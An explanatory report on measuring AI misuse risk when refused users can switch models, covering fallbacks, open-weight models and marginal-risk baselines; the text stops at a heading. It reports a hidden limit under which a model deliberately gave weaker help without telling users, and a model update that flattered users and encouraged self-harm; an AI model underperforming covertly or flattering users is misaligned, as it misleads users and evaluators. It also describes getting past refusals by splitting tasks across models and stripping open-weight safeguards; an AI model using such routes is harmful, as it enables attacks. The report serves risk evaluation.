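# Measuring AI risk when users can switch between models

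## What a test of one model leaves out

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before release, and rely on the results to decide how widely to release a model and what protections to put around it. Most of these tests are single-model evaluations, which report the capability or behaviour of one model without considering what other tools its users have. But most people can use several AI models, as well as search engines and specialised apps, so someone refused by one model can ask another. How much harm a refusal prevents therefore depends partly on products the test didn't cover.

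### How a single-model evaluation works

Developers measure what a model can do separately from what it will do when asked. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defines harmful capability as a model's capacity to enhance a user's ability to cause harm, and refusal as a non-informative response to a query. Testers use a set of tasks to give the model a capability score. They use a set of harmful requests to find its compliance rate, the share it answers instead of refusing. A very capable model can have a compliance rate near zero.

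One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted users. On two long virology tasks about acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies. It met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens, and even the "low concern" mark requires all 10. Some of the scores in this part of the card come from an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals make a model look less capable than it is.

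These scores help the developer judge whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the developer has committed to act. Anthropic's threshold CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, though it calls this a conservative reading and says that it is hard to be fully confident. Models that reach the threshold require safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit harmful use. For CB-1, these include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who gets exemptions, and rapid responses to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's protections.

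OpenAI takes a similar approach, counting a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach that level, and OpenAI strengthened its protections in response.

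Deciding whether a score meets a threshold takes a lot of judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the biology numbers in Anthropic's November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had gone up again, and that nobody outside the company could tell which number would have triggered the next threshold.

On willingness, Anthropic publishes the share of harmful requests to which the model gave a harmless response. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, this share was 94.67% when testers used the programming interface directly, and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where standing instructions from Anthropic accompany every conversation. The implied compliance rates are about 5.3% and 0.5%, an elevenfold difference for the same model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) criticises benchmarks for studying only one access layer, which ordinary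 users mostly don't use. Both of Anthropic's figures also exclude the effect of the classifiers that run in the finished product. OpenAI likewise tests its models without system-level safeguards, on deliberately hard prompts, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A compliance rate is therefore an unreliable guide to how often people get harmful help, even from a single model.

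*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety rules, suggests using the refusal rate on a dataset as an easy way to make vague safeguard targets quantitative. However, a developer could fully meet such a target without preventing any harm.

### A perfect score that changes nothing

Suppose 1,000 people want help writing phishing emails, and all of them ask assistant A first. A helps 400 and refuses 600. Those 600 go to assistant B, which is made by another company and helps everyone who asks, so all 1,000 get their emails. A's developer then retrains A to refuse every such request. A's compliance rate falls from 40% to zero, the best possible score, but the 400 people it used to help now go to B, and all 1,000 still get their emails.

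B is a substitute for A, meaning that these users could use it for the same task at acceptable cost and effort. The retraining is a restriction, and the movement of the 400 is displacement.

Real people are less persistent than this. If one in four gives up when A refuses, 850 people get help before the change (400 from A and 450 from B) and 750 get it afterwards. The restriction stops 100 people, not the 400 someone would guess from A's compliance rate alone. This count is still crude because it ignores that B's emails may be worse than A's and that switching takes time. Either could matter a good deal for tasks harder than phishing.

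### Where a refused user can go

The most obvious switch is to another developer's model, and the differences between developers are large. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested many models with harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Claude models gave harmful answers at a rate near zero, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 11.67% of the time. Jailbreaks widened the gaps between models. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reports that the cost of breaking the safeguards of frontier models varied by more than a hundredfold. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail in its tests, but users can choose a model whose safeguards cost less to break. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make misuse easier still, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw the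 model.

A user can also stay with the same developer and change models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the safeguards of the finished product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests for coding and computer work at the lowest rate of the models in the comparison. Nor is the older version always the more permissive one. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer default refusals than their predecessors. (Fewer refusals can mean better judgment about harmless requests, so this alone doesn't show that the newer models are more dangerous.)

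Sometimes the developer makes the switch for the user. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and when it blocks a biology request, Opus 5 does. Passing a blocked request to a less capable model from the same company is called a fallback, and evaluators have not agreed on how to score it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* recounts that when testing the earlier Fable 5, Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers as part of the result, while another testing firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Those tests measured usefulness, but a safety tester must also decide whether a request that Fable blocks and Opus answers counts as a refusal.

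Finally, users can switch to a different sort of tool, such as a search engine, a textbook or an app built for one purpose, like making fake nude images. Anthropic's evaluations partly account for this. Its expert testers rate a model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Higher grades compare the model with increasingly senior human specialists. The scale does not include comparisons with other companies' models, although such a comparison is one way to measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds relative to a stated baseline.

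In all of these cases one tool replaces another, but people can also use several together. The risk then depends on complementarity, the extent to which models used together achieve more than the best of them alone. For example, one model may be a strong programmer that refuses anything malicious, and another a weak programmer that refuses nothing. An attacker may fail with either model alone but can ask the strong one for harmless-looking pieces and have the weak one put them together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* reports experiments in which such pairs did far better than either model alone.

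In a similar case from Anthropic's own testing, the outside firm Trajectory Labs used about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests to try to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. The testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one with the help of a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided. If so, this was a case of substitution, and Fable 5.1 contributed little that the attacker lacked. Checking this requires a run with the weaker model by itself.

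A stricter refusal policy sends users elsewhere when other models can replace the restricted one. When models complement one another, the policy may not affect an attacker at all, because the strong model never receives a request that looks harmful. Testing every model on the market individually would miss these effects. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes a similar criticism of evaluations of single applications, arguing that evaluators examine the underlying model or the finished product but overlook how the components in between interact.

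### Misuse and accidents call for different measures

Which of these movements matters most depends on how the harm happens. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) separates malicious use, where someone sets out to do harm, from malfunctions, where the system fails people who meant no harm.

A person with a harmful aim can try several models and may need only one that is both permissive and capable. The useful measure is therefore the best result that person can get from any available tool. An average across models would be badly misleading. If nine of ten equally capable models always refuse and the tenth always helps, the average compliance rate is 10%, but an attacker who finds the tenth gets help every time.

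Someone asking about a rash uses whatever model is at hand rather than looking for a permissive one, and trusts the answer, which may be wrong. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a model that recommends swallowing a toxic substance. This kind of harm grows with the number of people exposed, so measuring it has to involve multiplying each model's rate of harmful answers by the number of questions it receives, then adding up the results for all models.

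Some invented figures show how much the two measures can differ. Assistant A answers 10 million health questions a month and gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000, which makes 1,000 harmful answers. Assistant B answers 10,000 questions and gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100, which makes 100. A gives ten times as many harmful answers as B, even though its rate of harmful answers is a hundredth of B's. Suppose A's developer stops it from answering health questions, and 5% of those questions move to B. B then gives 5,000 more harmful answers, and the monthly total rises from 1,100 to 5,100. In the phishing example, displacement cancelled the benefit of the restriction, but here it leaves people worse off than before. The restriction would have helped if those users had moved to a good medical reference site instead.

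The rate of harmful answers per request doesn't capture patterns that build up across conversations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that harm often comes from the sum of a system's behaviour over time. It cites the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Across many separate chats, the model had given harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

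Some risks also belong to both kinds. Fraud is deliberate, but the damage depends on how many fraudsters get help as well as on the best tool available to them. Developers' headline scores tend to combine all these risks into a single percentage. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, and most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to give an injection dose but then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Disordered eating and targeted violence accounted for smaller parts of the gap. The risk to someone vulnerable to an overdose or an eating disorder depends mostly on the model they already use, while the risk from someone planning violence depends on the most helpful model they can find.

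### Why developers still test one model at a time

Developers have good practical reasons for focusing on their own models. A developer decides whether to release its own model, which is the only one it can retrain or withdraw, and it has access to that model that nobody else has. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house, on several training snapshots, including the helpful-only version. It could not do this with a competitor's closed model. For other companies' models, it ran some tests itself but generally took figures from their published results or public leaderboards. Bengio and colleagues note that outside testers have trouble getting enough access to models. Published results are also hard to compare. OpenAI warns that even scores from its own earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets keep changing.

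The law also gives a developer much more reason to document what its own model did than to find out what a refused user did next with another developer's model. Anthropic uses a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI to show how it meets its obligations for its own models. Ordinary tort, criminal and contract law applies to AI companies as well, though Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain how well liability rules will work when responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders and users.

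Anthropic's periodic risk reports, the latest from August 2026, cover all of its models together. Their stated purpose is to assess the risks that Anthropic's models pose, which leaves out what happens when a user switches to another company's model.

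## Deciding which models and tools to test together

To account for switching, an evaluator needs to identify the option set, which is all the models and tools that a given group of users could realistically use for a given task. No leaderboard provides this list, because a model that one group uses every day may be unavailable to another.

### Naming the harm and the users

The evaluator starts by naming a harm, preferably a narrow one. "Cybercrime" is too broad, because a model may refuse one part of it and help with another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, reports an example in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused most of a set of 30 cyber requests that had an openly malicious purpose. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved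 building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. GLM-5.2 is therefore a poor substitute for another model when a user makes openly malicious requests, but a good one when a user asks for an exploit without explaining why.

The next choice is the user group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers a different type of attacker for each weapons risk. These are individuals or small groups with limited resources for known chemical and biological weapons, and moderately resourced attackers, such as teams with expert backing, for new weapons. Each group should be fairly uniform. If one novice in twenty owns a gaming computer that can run a small model, it is better to treat those novices as a separate group than to assume that all twenty have one.

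The evaluator then lists everything the group might use, including the developer's older models, modified copies of open-weight models, and ordinary search engines. The same model can appear more than once, as with GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's online service and GLM-5.2 on a private server. CAISI ran a downloaded copy on its own servers and warns that results might differ on Z.ai's service or another company's, especially in tests of safeguards.

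### Keeping or dropping each item

Each item stays or goes according to its capability, access, price, technical effort and safeguards, and whether the group knows that it exists.

On capability, a model or tool has to be good enough for the harm in question, counting all the attempts a user can make, so average performance can mislead. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which an evaluator who dropped it because of its average would miss. If each attempt had an independent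 10% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attacker might not get ten attempts at a real target. Kimi K3 also does fall short for some harms. In a test on 41 browser flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

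Price matters less than one might expect. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with the DeepSeek model would therefore cost about $12. Harder jobs cost more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a running list of findings called *Open-weight models*. An October 2026 entry reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. That price would probably deter a curious teenager but not a criminal business.

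An option set is not much use without a date, because access depends on things like vetting and can change within days. Mythos, for instance, is in very few people's option sets. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, so in between, people could use the model but not download it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to strengthen its safety and security controls. Claude Fable 5 was off the market for a time in June.

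Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it may take hardware that most people lack. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a phone or an ordinary home computer. However, TechInformed notes that Moonshot's licence lets third parties deploy the model on their own infrastructure, so people may be able to use it through a website. People can also run smaller models themselves. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models of a year earlier, or even more recent ones.

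Safeguards are harder to use as a criterion, because a model that refuses at first may not keep refusing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison deserves some caution. But the previous version of GLM refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks, and CAISI has no such commercial interest. It makes sense to drop a well-guarded model from tests of models used alone, but not from tests of combinations, where it can still supply the harmless-looking parts.

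Evaluators have less evidence about whether the group knows of an item than about the other criteria. Download counts are a rough guide. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) mentions that people download OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from one website, but the count doesn't show who they are or what they do with it. Interviews with people like those in the group would be more informative. Knowledge also spreads, and a refusal can prompt someone to look for alternatives. When in doubt, the evaluator can run the analysis with and without the item and report whether the answer changes.

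If the list is still too long to test, an evaluator can drop any item that another one equals or beats on every criterion. For example, Kimi K3 outscored GLM-5.2 in the joint tests, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. It could therefore replace GLM-5.2 on the list for people who use hosted models, if it costs no more. For people who run models themselves, the evaluator would first have to check that Kimi K3 isn't too big for their hardware.

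### A novice with a phone and a team with its own servers

Suppose the harm is a break-in at a small company with a poorly defended network. One group is novices with only a phone, and the other is a skilled team with its own servers. A reasonable first sorting, as of December 2026, looks like this.

| Item | Novice with a phone | Skilled team with servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, public version | Keep, with the fallback to Opus 4.8 | Keep, mainly for harmless-looking parts of the work |
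| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Drop: vetted users only | Drop, unless a member has passed vetting |
| Claude Opus 4.6, an older model | Keep only if novices know that they can still get it | Keep |
| Kimi K3 on a hosted service | Keep | Keep |
| Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 on the user's own hardware | Drop: no hardware or skill | Keep, without safeguards |
| Small open-weight model for a home computer | Drop: no computer | Drop: the team can run better ones |
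| Search engine and published guides | Keep | Keep, though they add little |

The novices can use only the products companies sell, with their safeguards in place. The team can also use models whose safeguards it has removed. If Moonshot made its hosted service stricter, the novices might lose their most helpful option, but the team would keep using its own copy.

The two groups also get different results from the same model. In the government tests, models worked as agents that had software tools and could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). A skilled team can build a similar setup, but a novice using a phone app has only the tools the app provides. The published scores are therefore a fair guide to what the team could do, but they probably overstate what novices could do.

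The table would change for a different harm. For fake nude images, a novice's best option might be a purpose-built app, and the models' hacking scores would be irrelevant.

### Why open-weight models usually belong in the set

When a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can change it or take it down. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back to an earlier version in 2025 after testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because people already had copies. A developer also can't monitor how people use a model on their own machines or ban them from using it.

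Open-weight models also have much weaker safeguards. Anyone who runs such a model can easily switch off filters that sit outside it. Refusals that developers train into the model are harder to remove, but according to Casper and colleagues, enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model. Most users wouldn't have to do this themselves, because thousands of text models with their safeguards already disabled are in circulation. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

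For this reason, CAISI treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. The tests used only prompts and left the model's trained refusals intact. If a group knows how to modify an open-weight model or where to find a modified one, the evaluator should assume that the model will comply with every request and test only its capabilities.

Open-weight models matter less when none is good enough for the task, or when the group being studied can't access one. They also matter less for accidents, where people aren't looking for a permissive model.

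### How far behind the open-weight models are

Whether any open-weight model is good enough depends on the gap between the best open-weight and closed models. Evaluators usually express this gap as the number of months since closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. The most recent figure for hacking is from October 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

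In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading models in general ability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It used a lenient test, counting the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these reruns. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

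AISI compared models on hacking tasks in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a technically minded novice could solve to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

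| Source | Date | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available each day | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
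| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The spread in these gaps is partly real and partly a result of how they were measured. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's general tests but matched a model only five months older on AISI's short hacking tasks. On AISI's simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't even the best model of its time. Because the gap depends on the test, the evaluator needs the one measured on tasks closest to the harm and, if possible, to the way the group would use the model.

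Developers' own scores are a bad basis for choosing which models to test together. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private software benchmark built by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models generally do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. The true gap may therefore be larger than four months. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, which may make the gap larger still, although a model that nobody outside the company can use isn't in the public's option set.

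The number of months by which open-weight models trail closed ones indicates roughly how long an evaluation stays valid. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, an evaluator could have argued that attackers would have to get past Anthropic's safeguards to use hacking ability of that level, at least if open-weight models were the only alternative. That argument held for a little over four months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI found its hacking ability to be similar, and anyone with suitable hardware could use it without Anthropic's safeguards.

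Based on current figures, a cautious evaluator would plan to repeat a cyber evaluation of a leading closed model after about four months, or sooner if a strong open-weight model came out. But the gap between closed and open-weight models may change. AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025, and warns that its newer figure doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

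The gap is also a poor measure of what a refused user loses by switching. For their capability tests, CAISI and AISI switched off the outer safeguards that members of the public face when they use leading closed models. If a closed model blocks a request outright, an open-weight model seven months behind may still be the most capable one that will answer.

### Products that contain several models

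Some items on the list combine several models under one name. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that cybersecurity and biology questions would go to a different model, Opus 4.8. By August, biology questions were going to the newer Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check both what the user asks and what Fable 5 writes. When a classifier detects a protected biology task or a harmful output, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which knows less biology and so can't help a malicious user as much. The user sees a notice of the switch.

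At launch, Anthropic set the classifier to block almost all biology questions, including ones that were almost certainly harmless. It preferred this to delaying the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the version it announced on 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results and answer ordinary health questions, while questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. (Professionals who pass Anthropic's checks can get looser safeguards, so they have a different option set again.)

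A biology test of the public Fable 5 in June was therefore largely a test of Opus 4.8. After 7 August, Fable 5 itself answered about 85% of the biology questions that would previously have triggered the fallback. Test results from before the change don't show what users got afterwards, even though the product kept the same name.

The 85% figure also doesn't show whether the product became more dangerous. It measures how often the classifier fires, which can fall because the classifier makes fewer mistakes about harmless questions or because it misses more harmful ones. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally catches harmful questions and professional research with possible harmful uses, but it didn't publish a miss rate.

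A proper test of such a product has to cover the classifier, the fallback model and the path between them. Some invented numbers show why the classifier alone won't do. Say it catches 98% of harmful biology requests. Fable 5 gives a harmful answer to half of those that slip through, and the fallback model to 10% of those that it receives. The product's overall rate of harmful answers is then

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.108, or about 11%.

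The fallback model gives nine-tenths of those harmful answers. Even a classifier that caught 99.9% of harmful requests would only reduce the rate to about 10%. The fallback model's answers should be less useful to an attacker, which is the point of the design, but evaluators need to check this on the requests that reach it, because its average score on ordinary biology questions isn't enough to establish this.

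The sum also treats every request as a separate event, although requests in a real conversation are often connected. Testing the path would show how much of Fable 5's answer a user can read before the classifier stops it, whether the fallback model receives the earlier part of the conversation, and whether the next question goes back to Fable 5. If a user can start a task with one model and finish it with the other, the product as a whole may help an attacker more than either model tested alone.

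Fable 5 originally had another restriction that, unlike a fallback, testers could not see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card described it. When users asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 would still answer but deliberately give weaker help without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

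AI researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage", and even some people who usually side with Anthropic on safety objected. Within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

A hidden limit can mislead evaluators because deliberately weak answers look like a lack of ability. Anyone testing Fable 5 on AI research through the public product would have scored it too low and had no reason to suspect the error. A hidden limit might reduce switching among users who haven't heard about it, because they don't know they got a worse answer and so have no reason to try another model. However, Anthropic disclosed this limit in its system card on the day of the launch.

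### Older versions that stay on sale

Customers can often still buy a developer's older models, though the newest one usually gets the attention. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered 10 out of 10 direct requests for sexually explicit content. Anthropic's policy forbids such content, and newer Claude versions resisted the requests. Ten requests is a small sample and, if they were independent, the result is consistent with a true compliance rate as low as about 70%, which is still very high for something the policy prohibits. Opus 4.6 was still on sale in November, and Anthropic gives 5 February 2027 as the earliest date it might retire the model.

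The older version isn't always more permissive, so an evaluator can't tell in advance which version is the weak point. It takes fairly little effort to run one set of harmful requests through every version still on sale and then more thoroughly test any version that stands out.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the first under the third version of the company's safety framework, partly covered older models. It also included models that only staff can use, but most of the analysis concerned Opus 4.6, then the most capable. The section on sabotage by AI models had about three pages on two others, a variant of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and a version of Sonnet 4.5 for government customers. The sections on automated research and on new chemical and biological weapons each had at most about a page on other models.

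Anthropic chose its models differently for known chemical and biological weapons. It examined Opus 4.6, which had the stronger protections, and Sonnet 4, its most capable model with only the lighter protections, which included harmlessness training but no real-time classifiers. This is a sensible way to shorten the list of models to test, because if the most capable model at a given level of protection poses little risk, weaker models at the same level should pose less. It assumes that models with the same stated protections are about equally willing to help, which an evaluator would need to check for each version. Anthropic also limited the report to catastrophic risks, so it would not have found what TechCrunch did, even though Opus 4.6 was the model it examined most closely.

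## Choosing what to compare a model with

Once evaluators have an option set, they must decide how much of the risk to attribute to each model in it. The same model can look very dangerous or nearly harmless, depending on what they compare it with.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk that a model, or a set of models, poses, whereas marginal risk is only what a model adds to a baseline, the situation used for comparison. Let R(B) be the expected harm per year when people have only the tools in baseline B, and R(B + m) the expected harm when they also have model m. Then

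marginal risk of m = R(B + m) − R(B).

Absolute risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). Differences in risk are easier to estimate. For example, an evaluator can test whether a model helps novices do a laboratory task better, even without knowing how many people want to build a weapon. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to organisations that replace an existing process with AI. These organisations often can't determine the error rate of either process, but they can still compare the two.

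An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose 200 people a year try to break into the computer networks of small clinics. If they all have a new model, 10% succeed whatever other tools they use, so there are 20 break-ins a year. The table shows how many there would be if the same people had only the tools in each baseline.

| Baseline | Break-ins without the new model | Break-ins the new model adds |
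|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 16 |
| The models of 2023 | 6 | 14 |
| The developer's previous model | 16 | 4 |
| The best competitor's model | 19 | 1 |

The new model adds either 16 break-ins or one, depending on what it is compared with. A developer who reports that the marginal risk is small without naming the comparison therefore gives readers little information.

This way of judging AI models owes a lot to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that many warnings about open-weight models fail to compare them with what people can already use. For example, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet.

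Kapoor and colleagues propose a framework with six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

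They still found that open models posed considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images, because modified versions let people without special skills make images of specific victims. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. That judgment dates from February 2024, well before open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 could write working Firefox exploits, so an estimate of marginal risk needs a date, just as an option set does.

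Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and that it can't account for risks nobody has thought of.

### Five possible baselines

Comparing a model against no AI at all shows what AI adds to search engines, textbooks and human effort. This is useful to a government that wants to know how much AI has changed a threat, but less useful to a developer deciding whether to restrict one model. In the clinic example, the new model adds 16 break-ins compared with no AI, but withdrawing it would prevent only one if everyone moved to the best competitor's model. Test conditions without AI are also getting harder to create. For one 2025 trial, researchers had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, so the control group used a version of the internet that few people still use.

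Comparisons with human performance usually compare test scores rather than two situations. They show whether a model has reached a level that takes people years of training. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But this score doesn't show what a novice could do with the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. Evaluators can then see whether the AI helps people, and whether people add anything to what the AI can do alone.

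Evaluators can measure how far risk has risen since a fixed past date, such as 2023, by comparing each new model with the models available then. Because this baseline doesn't move, results from different years are comparable. However, this method attributes the whole increase to each new model, even if five others already offer the same help. Companies also regularly retire their closed models, so evaluators may have to rely on old test results that nobody can check or extend.

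A developer's own previous model is the easiest baseline to test, because the developer has full access to both models. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it measured harmless-response rates for Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Such a comparison can show that an update made a model less safe, but not whether the previous model was acceptable. It also leaves out other companies' models.

Comparing a model with a competitor's comes closest to showing what users could do instead if the model refused them. But developers know much less about a competitor's model than about their own, particularly about its safeguards. Williams and colleagues also say that a second risky model adds nothing to the risk of misuse only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely. The argument that a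 second model adds no risk doesn't work for accidents, since a second model that gives bad health advice exposes more people to it.

For questions about switching, it's better to compare a model with the full set of other options available to users, because a user the model refuses isn't limited to one competitor.

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) sorts baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety frameworks were inconsistent about which type they used.

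A June 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, shows that companies used different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards. Microsoft's baseline included open-weight models that were already available, and Meta's included other frontier models. Amazon compared its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools", but it is unclear whether that includes other companies' AI.

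### OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

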